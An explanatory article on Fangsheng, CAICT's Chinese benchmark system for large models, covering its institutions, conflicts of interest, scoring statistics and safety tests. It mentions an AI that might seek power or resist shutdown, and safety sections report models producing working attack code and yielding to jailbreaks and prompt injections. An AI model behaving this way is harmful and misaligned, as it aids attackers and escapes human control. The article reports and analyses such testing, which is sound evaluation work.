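# Fangsheng, CAICT's benchmark system for Chinese large models

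## What Fangsheng is and who runs it

Fangsheng (方升) is a Chinese system of benchmarks for large AI models, which its operators also call FactTesting. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), runs it with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an association of companies and research bodies that CAICT leads. They test models in dated rounds, usually one a quarter. Between 2024 and April 2025 they completed six rounds and tested more than 200 models, both open-source and proprietary. Those totals come from Baidu Tech Salon's *Release of the 'Fangsheng' Large Model Benchmark Results (Q1 2025)*, and Baidu's own models were among those tested.

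### Large models and benchmarks

A large model is an AI model with very many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Chinese documents use the term (大模型) for both language models, such as those behind chatbots, and models that handle images or video. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing models. A simple one might have 1,000 questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Buyers use such scores to choose a product, and developers use them to find weaknesses. *Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models*, by Jiang, Li and Miao, describes these uses as the practical value of testing.

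Public benchmarks become less reliable over time, partly because of data contamination. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and published tests tend to end up in that text. If a model can answer 60% of unseen questions but has memorised the answers to 30% of a test, it scores 30% plus 60% of the remaining 70%, or 72%. It then ranks above a better model that can answer 70% and has never seen the test. Developers can also tune a model towards a well-known test without copying any of it, so that its score rises faster than its usefulness. *LLMEval-3*, a study of how to test language models fairly, treats contamination and this "leaderboard overfitting" as the two main weaknesses of fixed test sets.

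A test also stops being informative once most models do very well on it. On a 1,000-question test, a score of 97% has a margin of error of about one percentage point from chance alone, so models scoring 96.5%, 97% and 97.5% are hard to rank reliably. Some of the answers marked wrong may also reflect mistakes in the answer key.

Chinese commentators have made the related complaint that good scores do not predict good work. In June 2026, the technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost) questioned whether the leaderboards can be trusted, since high scores do not show which model is better to use (*大模型榜单，能不能信？*). At the release of Fangsheng-Code2.0, CAICT's newest coding benchmark, Fudan University vice-dean Peng Xin compared most existing coding tests to a contest ring and said that they do not check whether a model can do real development work (ITBear, *方升-Code2.0发布*, 2026).

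The usual remedy for leakage is to keep the questions private and draw fresh ones for each run. *LLMEval-3* does this from a bank of 220,000 graduate-level questions. Outsiders then can't inspect the questions, the answer key or the marking, and have to trust whoever holds them. Much of Fangsheng is not public either, so how far its scores can be trusted depends heavily on the organisations behind it.

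### The institutions and their links

The fullest outside account of those organisations is *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published in October 2024. IAPS wrote it to find Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes, and it names CAICT as a promising counterpart for work on evaluations.

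MIIT is CAICT's parent ministry. CAICT studies many areas of technology, and its experts contribute to policy and legislation and often publish articles that set out the ministry's view of current issues. Since 2018, CAICT has tested AI systems made by other organisations.

Industry takes part through AIIA, an alliance led by CAICT. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, counted more than 500 members in a 2021 study, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI. Universities also belong. CAICT and AIIA share so many projects that IAPS discusses them together.

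The MIIT Key Laboratory for AI Critical Technology and Applications Evaluation formally belongs to the ministry but operates inside CAICT. Chinese ministries use "key laboratories" to direct research in their priority fields, and the ministry-level ones rank below the better-known State Key Laboratories. An expert told IAPS that the laboratory does technical work on some AI topics under CAICT's management, and every description of its work that IAPS found prominently mentioned CAICT. Its website is a subdomain of AIIA's, although until early 2024 the page header named only CAICT. For most purposes, outsiders can treat the laboratory as CAICT's testing department.

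In a round of Fangsheng, CAICT and its laboratory supply the test system and technical staff, while AIIA supplies the forum and much of the publicity. AIIA announced the results for the first quarter of 2025 at its plenary meeting in Nanjing on 9 April 2025. Companies and research institutes provide the models, and some companies also provide test data. These accounts do not describe MIIT as running tests. The rest of the division of labour is unclear, including who writes the questions and who signs off the scores. Baidu Tech Salon credits AIIA with building the system, while IAPS credits CAICT, but the difference probably matters less than it seems because CAICT leads AIIA.

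### Launch, name and aims

CAICT released Fangsheng around the start of 2024. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites a launch notice dated 2 January 2024 on the science pages of the Chinese portal China.com.cn, with the translated headline "CAICT Releases the 'Fangsheng' Large Model Benchmarking and Evaluation System". The release therefore came on that day or shortly before, and a late December release would explain why some accounts give 2023. Baidu Geek Talk's *What Do the Latest AIIA FactTesting Benchmarks Reveal* says the system was built "since 2024", but its sister text from Baidu Tech Salon uses the same words for the test rounds. The second version fits better, because CAICT must have built most of the system in 2023 if it could announce a working one on 2 January.

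IAPS concludes that Fangsheng appears to be version 3.0 of an evaluation platform that CAICT launched in 2022 and updated in 2023, under a different name each time. CAICT published the new version with Tianjin University, the State Key Laboratory for Cognitive Intelligence, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute.

The name means "square sheng" and refers to the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history. A sheng is a Chinese unit of volume. The name suits CAICT's aim of making its tests the common standard for an industry in which each company can otherwise pick the benchmarks that make it look good.

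CAICT says it designed Fangsheng to assess AI products and services as a whole, including what a model can do, how mature an application or service is, and how safe it is. In a mid-2024 research report on the system, CAICT listed supporting regulation as one of Fangsheng's four key purposes. The passage on regulation called the latent safety risks of AI a "sword of Damocles" and cited neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's fears that AI might take over from humanity. Baidu's summary instead presents Fangsheng as a verification platform for the industry. To serve both regulators and the industry, CAICT has to find faults, including ones that companies would rather keep quiet, and still make companies want to take part.

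### Fangsheng and CAICT's other tests

CAICT runs several test programmes at once, and the names are easy to mix up.

"Trustworthy AI" (可信AI) is older than Fangsheng and works more like certification. A company submits a product or service, CAICT assesses it against set requirements, and the company can then advertise the level it reached. In March 2024, a trade site announced under the words "Highest level!" that Baidu's cloud business had passed a CAICT assessment of knowledge management with large models. The 2021 programme covered the quality of products such as machine translation, the maturity of applications, and "trustworthiness risk", a category largely about content governance. The laboratory assessed 107 products and services from more than 60 companies that year, and almost 300 overall, according to its sign-up page. Fangsheng instead runs many models through the same tests in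 one round and ranks them.

Fangsheng is hard to separate from CAICT's Trustworthy AI programme because its 2023 predecessor used the Trustworthy AI name. IAPS reports that CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from more than 30 organisations by March 2024, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. It cites this as evidence of the industry's use of CAICT's evaluation services in general, not of Fangsheng in particular. The CAICT notice behind the figure is about the "Trustworthy AI large model evaluation system", so the count may well include assessments from before Fangsheng existed. Tests of AI agents, systems that pursue goals and use software tools, have also been linked to both programmes. CAICT began evaluating agents under the Trustworthy AI name in April 2024, and a year later AIIA described early research on agent testing as part of Fangsheng.

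AISHPerf is CAICT's separate benchmark series for the hardware and software on which AI runs. Version 3.0 came out in June 2026 with two new benchmarks, according to 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily) in *中国信通院发布AI Infra运维领域首个评测基准* (2026). One tests agents that diagnose faults in AI computing clusters, using 103 test cases across 22 fault areas and six types of chip, five of them Chinese. The other tests agents that write the low-level routines AI chips execute. A month later CAICT began work on another AISHPerf benchmark, for the performance of systems that train and run large models, according to 证券时报's *中国信通院正式启动“AISHPerf大模型训练与推理工程实践性能基准研究工作”*. AISHPerf now tests AI agents as well as machines, but it still differs from Fangsheng in its subject, the running of AI infrastructure.

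Sources disagree about whether the AI Safety Benchmark, a series of safety tests that CAICT and AIIA started in 2024, is part of Fangsheng. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes Fangsheng in its text as including a safety component that CAICT first published separately as the AI Safety Benchmark, but a table in the same work lists the two as separate initiatives and connects the key laboratory only with Fangsheng. Jeffrey Ding, who writes a newsletter of translations from Chinese, covered the first safety results in April 2024 in *First results from CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark* (Ding, 2024), which presents the series as a CAICT project and does not mention Fangsheng.

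CAICT may have started the safety tests separately and later brought them under the Fangsheng label, which would reconcile these accounts. But when CAICT invited companies to the third-quarter safety round in August 2024, after its research report on Fangsheng had appeared, the invitation's headline still referred only to a "large model safety benchmark". Baidu's 2025 description of Fangsheng's scope ranges from language ability to text-to-video but does not include safety. The two series have separate rounds and results, so a high Fangsheng ranking is not evidence that a model did well on safety.

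Fangsheng can be confused with a separate safety benchmark that is not a CAICT project. BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* reports that the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which also answers to MIIT, has been recruiting companies and experts to help build it.

### Why companies take part, and the conflict of interest

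Several experts told IAPS that companies enter CAICT's evaluations largely for commercial reasons. A good score from a body under the ministry helps persuade customers that a product is sound. Baidu, for example, announced that in the 2025 results its Wenxin 4.5 model came first in basic abilities and its Wenxin X1 model came first in reasoning. It also praised both models at length and told readers where they could use them for free. Companies that rank low have no reason to publish such announcements, and Fangsheng's many categories produce many winners. Anyone who pieces together its results from company announcements will therefore see mostly winners.

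CAICT leads an alliance whose value depends on companies joining and cooperating, and it also ranks the products of companies in that alliance. An embarrassing result could lead a member to leave. Even if this pressure doesn't affect the scoring, it could influence which abilities CAICT chooses to test and how much of the ranking it publishes. Some of its partners also have a stake in the results. BAAI, for example, helped publish Fangsheng and develops its own large models.

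The conflict is most concrete in the test data. ITBear reports that an expert who worked on Fangsheng-Code2.0 said the project had arranged to build data jointly with several leading technology companies. It is sharper in AISHPerf, whose 103 fault-finding cases come from nearly ten billion records of operations at Infinigence (无问芯穹), a Shanghai company that gave technical support for both of the new benchmarks. A company in that position knows the material better than its rivals do and may have trained its own systems on it. If it then enters the test, the result is the kind of contamination that private questions should prevent.

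Still, the arrangement has real advantages. Code2.0 contains more than 5,000 items from actual software projects, which university researchers would struggle to collect because companies keep their code and fault logs private. If the problem with existing tests is that they do not resemble real work, the people who do that work have to help write better ones. An alliance with hundreds of members also gives CAICT a regular channel for requesting models and data, including proprietary models that cannot be downloaded. Companies also take a ranking more seriously when their competitors are in it. A tester with no ties to industry would be more independent, but it would probably have fewer models to test and less realistic material to test them on.

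These advantages make the tests more relevant to real work but don't show that the marking is impartial. CAICT could keep most of them and reduce the conflict of interest if it named the companies that supplied data for each test, separately reported those companies' scores on the items they contributed, and published every participant's results, including poor ones.

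## How the capability tests work and what they have shown

Fangsheng consists of indicators (the abilities CAICT wants to measure), test methods, datasets and software tools. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）*, a report on the development of the AI industry, outlines these parts and summarizes the results. Most of the finer detail is second-hand, including the design of the newest coding test, which comes from an ITBear news report, and the names of the models that led the early 2025 round, which come from Baidu.

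### Choosing what to test

In 2025 AIIA extended Fangsheng beyond language models to those that interpret images or generate images or video from text. CAICT's summary of the results also covers agents and embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots or other physical machines. CAICT's mid-2024 research report on the system separates general, application and industry tests. Roughly, general tests measure abilities that many tasks need, such as reasoning, application tests cover a kind of work, and industry tests cover one sector of the economy.

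CAICT has had to make its tests harder. It says in its industry report that older public datasets such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems) no longer test the limits of what models can do. More recent figures from BenchLM, a site that collects benchmark results, support this. According to its count, cited by 钛媒体 in October 2026, the top score was 90 or more on 105 of the 295 benchmarks that had percentage scores and enough models to be useful.

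CAICT also complains that general tests are too far from actual use. Harder questions don't solve this, because a very difficult exam question may be no closer to office work than an easy one. CAICT says that most testing still works like an exam and that research on testing models in changing, realistic environments has only just begun.

### From questions to scores

According to CAICT, labelling and reviewing test data is expensive, and people still have to check the questions that automated methods generate. To build CAICT's AISHPerf test of fault-finding agents, for example, experienced operations engineers removed sensitive details from a company's records, labelled the records and discarded nearly all of them, according to 科技日报. The engineers sorted the remaining 103 cases into three levels of difficulty.

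CAICT calls its way of picking questions "adaptive dynamic testing" (自适应动态测试). In an ordinary adaptive exam, a right answer leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one, so the examiner can estimate a candidate's ability with fewer questions. The examiner must know the difficulty of every question beforehand, because candidates who face different questions can't be compared by the percentage they got right. "Dynamic" could also mean that CAICT changes the questions between rounds. Neither its industry report nor Baidu's accounts of the 2025 round explain the method, so it is unclear whether all models in a round answer the same questions.

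The tester then runs the models, under conditions that can greatly affect their scores. In a coding-agent test by SuperCLUE, another Chinese leaderboard, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max-0902 ran out of time on 69.23% of the tasks, according to 快科技's technology news report *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026). Its successor, Qwen4-Max, finished every task and scored 57.69%, a gain of 15.38 points. Some of that gain may come from finishing on time rather than writing better code.

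The older model's score also depended on how SuperCLUE treated unfinished tasks. It works out at 42.31%, although the model finished only 30.77% of the tasks. If both figures describe the same run, SuperCLUE must have given credit for some tasks that hit the time limit. Counting only finished tasks would have given the model 31% at most. Fangsheng's scores will be hard to interpret unless CAICT publishes its time limits and similar settings.

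Marking is simple when a question has one right answer, because a program can check the model's answer against it. Open-ended answers need a human or AI judge. CAICT says that human experts are expensive and that "judge models", AI models that mark other models' answers, are still biased. It also considers human preference useful for measuring qualities such as creativity, and cites LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

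Finally, the tester has to combine the scores, and the weights can decide which model ranks first. In SuperCLUE's July 2026 round, Kimi-K3 beat Qwen3.8-Max on agent coding by 75.79 to 68.42, but Qwen3.8-Max came first overall by 71.48 to 70.68. Coding made up 25% of the total. If it had made up a third, with the other five areas scaled down in proportion, Kimi-K3 would have narrowly come first.

### The coding test, Fangsheng-Code2.0

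CAICT released Fangsheng-Code2.0 in September 2026 at the China International Fair for Trade in Services. ITBear reports that Cao Feng, who heads the platform and engineering department of CAICT's AI institute, said earlier coding tests used tasks that had little to do with real development, had samples of uneven quality, and measured too few things.

To make the tasks more realistic, CAICT used the 5,000 or so items from actual software projects. Models have to write code, repair defects, write unit tests (small programs that check one piece of code), and interpret technical documents. CAICT selected 287 test cases and sorted them into basic, advanced and expert levels. ITBear calls the grading "dynamic" without explaining how it works. This may mean that CAICT moves a case to a lower level once most models can solve it.

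ITBear describes three of Code2.0's five classes of indicator. One is the basic quality of the code. Another, "engineering value", covers whether the code follows a company's coding rules, passes an automatic scan for faults, and is easy to maintain. A third covers efficiency and cost, including the resources a model uses and how much code it produces in a given time.

The engineering measures are a clear improvement on a simple pass rate, because code can give the right output and still be so badly organised that the next programmer has to rewrite it. Measuring the amount of code per unit of time is more doubtful, because a model could score well by writing fifty lines where ten would do. CAICT could avoid this by measuring the time and cost of each task that a model completes correctly. The weights also matter, because they could determine whether a cheap model that writes decent code ranks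 above an expensive one that writes excellent code.

The size of the test limits how finely it can rank models. If a model passes 60% of the 287 cases and every case counts equally, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 287) ≈ 0.057, or about 6 percentage points either way.

The margin for comparing two models is slightly different because both attempt the same cases, so it depends on how many cases only one of them passes. If that is 20% of the cases, or about 57, a gap of less than about 5 points could easily be chance. The uncertainty is greater within one level of difficulty. If the three levels are equally large, each has about 96 cases, and a score of 60% has a margin of about 10 points. Several cases from the same software project would add to the uncertainty, since a model that performs badly on that project may fail all of them.

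A test with all 5,000 items would have a margin of error of less than 1.5 points, but it would cost far more, particularly if each task takes a model a long time and an expert has to review the code. A set of 287 good cases is enough to tell a strong model from a mediocre one, but too few to rank five leading models within a few points of each other. CAICT would do better to report such models as tied.

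ITBear reports no model scores, so the release shows what CAICT wants to measure but not yet which models do well. CAICT plans to add more difficult data, including long tasks for teams of agents and for automated software testing. Qin Sisi, a senior manager at its AI institute, said that testing such teams means checking how well the agents cooperate and handle errors, as well as what each model can do alone.

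### What the rounds have reported

The round with named leaders covered the first quarter of 2025, and Wei Kai presented it on 9 April, according to Baidu Geek Talk. Baidu reported in two posts that Wenxin 4.5 ranked first in basic abilities and Wenxin X1 ranked first in reasoning. The posts don't give scores, runners-up or the number of models tested, so they don't show how large Baidu's leads were.

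The dates in Baidu Tech Salon's post show that the system can work quickly. Baidu released both models on 16 March, 24 days before the announcement, so CAICT either tested them within that time or had access before the release. The total of six rounds since the start of 2024 is one more than the number of quarters, so CAICT must have run at least one extra round or counted some tests separately. The total of more than 200 models averages about 34 a round, but a model tested in several rounds may be counted several times.

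CAICT's industry report sorts abilities by how well models perform on Fangsheng's tests and how fast they are improving. It describes models as a group and does not name any.

| | Improving fast | Improving slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Basic reasoning, deep research, recognising scenes and actions | Following instructions, working in several languages |
| **Weak** | Planning and decision-making, physical manipulation by robots | Learning on their own, interacting with people |

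These results describe the models of 2025, and some of the weak areas have probably improved since. The pattern of strengths and weaknesses is believable, because the strong abilities are mostly ones that developers had worked on for years. The rates of improvement are harder to trust, because measuring them requires scores that are comparable between rounds.

SuperCLUE's results show how misleading it can be to compare scores from different months. Qwen3.8-Max scored 71.48 in July 2026. The November figures imply a score of 43.22 for the version just before Qwen4-Max, apparently a September update of the same model. Alibaba is very unlikely to have made its model that much worse in two months, so SuperCLUE must have changed the test, for example by adding a section on very long texts. If CAICT also replaces its questions regularly, it needs a way to put old and new scores on one scale, but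 its industry report doesn't describe one.

CAICT also finds leading Chinese language models about level with foreign ones in basic abilities, but sees a clear gap in reasoning, which it calls one of the main causes of the overall difference. "Basic reasoning" can still be a strength in the table, because the table compares abilities with one another, not countries. The charts behind CAICT's comparison are credited to CAICT, with no mention of Fangsheng, but they use the same division into basic abilities and reasoning as the 2025 rankings, so the data probably comes from Fangsheng.

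CAICT's finding that Chinese models as a group are behind foreign rivals in reasoning is limited evidence that it doesn't publish only good news about the companies in its alliance, AIIA. No single company loses customers over a result about the whole group, and a gap with foreign rivals can help a ministry argue for more support for the industry. A poor score for a named AIIA member would be much stronger evidence of CAICT's independence.

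### Other Chinese leaderboards

SuperCLUE is the easiest benchmark to compare with Fangsheng because the press reports its scores. It grew out of CLUE, a community that builds tests for Chinese-language models. The July 2026 round covered 12 Chinese models, and 快科技 reported the weights of all six areas and the total scores of the top five. In November, Qwen4-Max scored 61.61, Kimi K3.1 Pro 61.46 and Tencent's Hy4 61.01. SuperCLUE treats models within one point of each other as tied, so all three shared first place among Chinese models. The phrase "among Chinese models" suggests that the full table includes foreign ones.

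The tie rule is sensible, but its one-point margin is probably too narrow. All the coding percentages in the November report are multiples of 1/26, so the coding test probably had 26 tasks, or a small multiple of 26. With 26 tasks, a score of 57.69% means 15 tasks passed, and a gain of 15.38 points means four more than before. The margin of error on that score is about 19 points. The total score also draws on other areas and is more stable, but a difference of one or two points is still weak evidence that one model is better.

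By this measure Code2.0, with 287 cases, is a much better coding test. Outsiders can work out the weakness of SuperCLUE's test only because SuperCLUE publishes exact scores. They can't check Fangsheng's 2025 rankings in the same way, because the announcement names only the models that came first.

OpenCompass, by contrast, is open-source software created by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that also develops its own models. CAICT's industry report lists it among the tools that have made testing more efficient. Anyone can download the code and run it on public datasets with any model they have access to, Chinese or foreign. If two groups get different results, they can compare their settings and find out why. The drawback of public questions is contamination, since models may have been trained on them.

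FlagEval belongs to BAAI, CAICT's partner in publishing Fangsheng, so it isn't a fully independent check. BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also have their own models to promote. CAICT does not sell a model, which is a point in its favour. A buyer would do best to look for models that do well on several of these leaderboards, since the leaderboards are unlikely to have the same faults.

### Hidden questions and outside checking

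The case for keeping questions secret is strong. CAICT acknowledges that cheating on leaderboards happens and says that methods for detecting contaminated models are immature. If testers can't reliably detect that a model has seen the questions, they have to keep the questions from it. CAICT's earlier AI report, *人工智能发展报告（2024年）* (2024), notes that MLCommons, an international industry consortium, also hid some of the questions in its 2024 safety test so that people could trust the results.

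Keeping the test questions secret works less well after they are first used. To test a proprietary model, CAICT normally has to send the questions to a system that the developer controls, and the developer can record them. A company that takes part every quarter could collect a large share of the question bank this way. The companies that help supply the data for Code2.0 already know some of that data. CAICT can replace the questions each time, but that makes rounds harder to compare. Keeping a few questions in every round would restore the comparison, but those questions would be the most likely to leak.

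Hidden questions also don't prevent some kinds of cheating. CAICT mentions "shell" models (套壳), where a company enters another developer's model under its own name. Such a model can still answer new questions well. CAICT says detecting shell models still depends on watermarks, hidden marks that a developer builds into its model. A company could also enter a version that is slower and more expensive than the one it sells. To catch that, CAICT would have to buy access as an ordinary customer and repeat part of the test.

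Hiding the test has these partial benefits, but it also prevents outsiders from finding a wrong answer in the key, a badly worded question or a selection of tasks that happens to suit one company. Open tests have such mistakes too, but users find them and complain. CAICT's conflict of interest makes this objection more serious.

CAICT could keep the questions secret during a round and publish them afterwards, along with each model's answers and marks. This wouldn't make cheating easier in the next round if it used new questions. If the 287 cases in Code2.0 are typical of the 5,000 items in the bank, the bank would last for 17 rounds, or more than four years of quarterly tests. It may run out sooner, because CAICT presumably picked the best cases first. Companies might also refuse to let CAICT publish code from their projects.

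Publishing a sample of used questions would let university researchers check the answer key and rerun the open models. Proprietary models would remain harder to check because companies often withdraw old versions. For those, CAICT could let an outside auditor see the questions and the original answers under a confidentiality agreement.

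## How CAICT tests safety and what it has found

CAICT publishes even less about individual models in its safety tests than in its capability rankings, which at least name the winners. It usually anonymises AI Safety Benchmark scores, so readers learn how the models did as a group but not individually.

### What the benchmark counts as anquan

The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both safety and security, and CAICT uses it broadly. A model can lose marks for repeating a stereotype, revealing personal data or producing illegal content. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* gives the categories as of August 2024:

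| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Social ethics | Bias and discrimination, insults and hatred, public order and morality, mental health, physical health, "AI consciousness" |
| Data security | Personal privacy, corporate confidentiality |
| "Bottom lines and red lines" | Politically sensitive content, illegal content |

The political content makes a total score hard to interpret. One model might beat another because it protects its users better or because it censors more, and only separate scores for each category would show which. IAPS also warns that bodies linked to the Chinese party-state may define public order and morality differently from safety institutes in democratic countries.

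In 2024 Fangsheng had 400,000 Chinese-language questions, covering text, images and video. By January 2026, CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）*, put the total at more than a million test items, with over 20 attack methods. In 2025 CAICT reorganised the tests under five headings: content, protection, applications, scenarios and "frontier". The report's text doesn't describe the tests under each heading, so the "frontier" label is weak evidence that CAICT now tests for the most severe risks.

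### Appeals for rights or for power

Two items under "AI consciousness", "anti-human inclinations" (反人类倾向) and 权利诉求 (quánlì sùqiú), have interested outside analysts because they may relate to humans losing control of AI. IAPS translates the second as "appeals for rights", while Jeffrey Ding translates it as "appeal for power".

IAPS's translation matches the characters CAICT used. 权利 means "rights", while 权力, which sounds the same, means "power". IAPS considers it possible that CAICT meant "power", because CAICT's graphic of the categories has two other obvious typos, one of which confuses two words that sound alike. IAPS still prefers "rights" because at least two Chinese legal texts use the same phrase for AI systems asking humans to grant them rights. The heading "AI consciousness" also fits "rights" better.

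Whether the item refers to power or rights affects how closely it relates to loss of control. Researchers worry that an AI system might seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. A chatbot that asks for rights might only mislead its users into thinking it is conscious. IAPS can't tell which concern CAICT had in mind.

On either reading, the item seems to test only what a model writes, so it is poor evidence about whether humans could control a particular model. A harmless model may write a speech about machine liberation because a user asked for science fiction, and a model that would resist being shut down may never mention it. The item does show that somebody at CAICT was thinking about the subject in 2024.

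### Scoring and the first results

CAICT used two scores in the first round, which it published in April 2024. If a model gets N questions, answers A of them accurately and appropriately, and refuses to answer R of them, the definitions that IAPS reports amount to:

Responsibility Score = A / N

Safety Score = (A + R) / N

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions well, refuses 250 and answers 50 badly. Its Responsibility Score is 70% and its Safety Score is 95%. The difference between the two scores is the share of questions the model refused. A model that refuses every question gets a Responsibility Score of 0% and a Safety Score of 100%, so the Safety Score means little without the Responsibility Score.

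Neither score accounts for how serious a bad answer is, so helping someone make a dangerous chemical lowers a model's score as much as making one rude remark. The Responsibility Score also seems to fall when a model rightly refuses a request, unless CAICT's markers count a well-explained refusal as an appropriate answer.

CAICT tested eight models with 6 billion to 72 billion parameters, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5, Zhipu's ChatGLM3, SenseTime's SenseChat and one foreign model, Meta's Llama 2. It gave them 7,343 questions, less than 2% of the question bank, in 12 areas, including gender, ethnic and religious bias, violent and pornographic content, dangerous chemicals, intellectual property and anti-human tendencies. Political content was not one of the 12, although "public order and morality" may have covered some of it.

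The round's 7,343 questions were enough to compare the models properly. For a model scoring 90%, the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points overall and about 2.4 points within one area of average size. But CAICT anonymised the scores, so readers couldn't tell whether the larger models were safer than the smaller ones, or whether Llama 2 did worse than the Chinese models on questions written in Chinese.

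### From attacks to hallucination

CAICT released its second-quarter results on 30 July 2024 and soon afterwards added prompt injections and jailbreaks to the test plan. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads, while a jailbreak words a forbidden request so that the model no longer refuses it. A model that refuses plain requests may still fail against either attack, so these tests are closer to what a determined user would do.

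In the fourth quarter of 2024, CAICT tried such attacks on seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Ding describes the round in *Abandoned?*, a mid-2025 issue of his ChinAI newsletter, and notes that CAICT again did not link scores to companies. The most useful result would be the difference between each model's scores with and without the attacks, because it would separate robust models from those that merely refuse obvious requests.

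The next update, on 8 May 2025, covered only hallucination, where a model states something false or contradicts the material it was given. Shi Lin, who heads safety work at CAICT's AI institute, described three kinds to 环球时报 (Global Times) in *人工智能幻觉，怎么破？* (2025). A model may invent facts, contradict itself or its instructions, or produce an image that doesn't match the text. CAICT's governance report explains how to test for the first two. Testers compare the model's factual claims with reliable sources or a set of known answers, and check whether its answer conflicts with the user's request or the earlier conversation.

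Ding reports in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* that all fifteen models in CAICT's hallucination results had hallucination rates above 10%, and that the rates varied widely. These are probably the results from May. CAICT's governance report gives minimum rates of 10% for language models and 30% for multimodal ones.

Those rates depend on how hard the test questions are, so they don't mean that one in ten everyday answers is false. Testers who want to tell models apart choose questions that some models will get wrong, and harder questions would have produced higher rates. The figures are most useful for comparing models, but the scores are anonymous. Shi advised the industry to prefer models with low hallucination rates when building products, but companies can't identify those models from anonymous scores.

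Hallucination is mostly a problem of quality, but Shi argues that it is also a safety problem because false text spreads online, ends up in the training data of later models and misleads the public, which could to some extent affect national security. It is also an easy subject for an industry alliance to agree on. Every model hallucinates, and Shi says that current designs can't eliminate the problem, so a bad result doesn't embarrass any particular developer.

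### The July 2025 test of coding models

CAICT's most detailed published safety test covers models that write software. In July 2025, CAICT rated 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk. CAICT published the full results on 24 November with a report on AI safety.

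AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, reports that CAICT had models write code from requests in ordinary language, rewrite existing code, and explain code. CAICT looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware.

The test data seems to be the set that CAICT describes in its governance report. CAICT took pieces of code from real open-source projects, turned them into risky requests and added techniques for getting round a model's refusals. The set has more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages, 14 kinds of programming task and 13 attack methods.

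Models did worst when writing code from ordinary language. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. It is unclear whether the 9.5% is a share of all outputs or only of the working ones, which would make it about 3% of the total (0.327 × 0.095). Either figure is worrying for tools that anyone can download, but the difference matters for estimating how many attacks would follow.

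Safeguards were also weak in other tests. Models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attacks meant to bypass their refusals. When CAICT asked them to rewrite code for a malicious purpose, they resisted 53.7% of the time. They also made mistakes when explaining code, although CAICT considered that ability harder to misuse.

The ratings combine two different problems, so a model that often writes buggy code and one that readily writes malware could both get a "medium". A software company would worry more about the first model, and a police force more about the second. Neither Ding nor Concordia AI gives the thresholds between the four levels, so it's hard to say how much worse "high" is than "medium".

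CAICT disclosed how many models came from each company, but Ding says in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that CAICT anonymised most of the results. Eleven models were medium or high risk, and DeepSeek and Zhipu had only six models between them, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk. We can't tell from these totals which company made the two high-risk models.

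A reasonable argument for this secrecy is that naming the model that writes malware most readily would tell criminals which one to use, and a developer can't recall an open-source model once people have downloaded it. But criminals can also download all 15 and try them. Ordinary buyers are less likely to do that, so they lose more from the anonymity. CAICT could give developers a few months to respond and then publish the names. The US government has published such results with the model named. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls a newer Zhipu model's performance on safeguards and security mixed.

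CAICT did not name the models here, but it did identify three of the country's best-known developers. This is therefore stronger evidence that it will publish bad news than its finding of a gap in reasoning.

### Sensitive content in DeepSeek R1's reasoning

The November report also includes a joint test of the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 by CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before answering. CAICT and Ant found that 6% of these reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and the report calls this a "new type of content security risk".

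The risk arises because a company may check only the final answer. If a user asks about a forbidden subject, a model might go through the forbidden material in its reasoning and then decline to answer, but anyone who can see the reasoning would still have the material.

Ding's account doesn't give enough context to interpret the 6% figure. That rate would be high for everyday questions but might be low for questions chosen to provoke the model. "Sensitive categories" could mean instructions for causing harm or just a mention of a political subject. A model sometimes has to reason about why a request is dangerous to refuse it, so some of the 6% may be the safeguards working as intended.

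CAICT also reports that a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, which Ding's account doesn't name, produced harmful output three times as often under attack, an increase of 200%. This shows that attacks worked on the model but not how dangerous it was, because the rate could have risen from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

### Did the tests become narrower?

Ding concluded in *Abandoned?* that CAICT's tests had narrowed. The first round included subjects such as anti-human tendencies, while the May 2025 update covered only hallucination. He repeated the point when writing about CAICT's governance report, where the only benchmark results he found were again about hallucination.

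Ding withdrew this judgement after reading the November report. He wrote that he had "wrongly determined" that the scope had shrunk, because he had missed the detailed tests of coding models. His correction is partly justified, since CAICT examined one serious risk in more depth in 2025 than in 2024. But the coding tests don't show that CAICT kept testing for "appeals for rights" or anti-human tendencies, so his original observation may still hold for those items.

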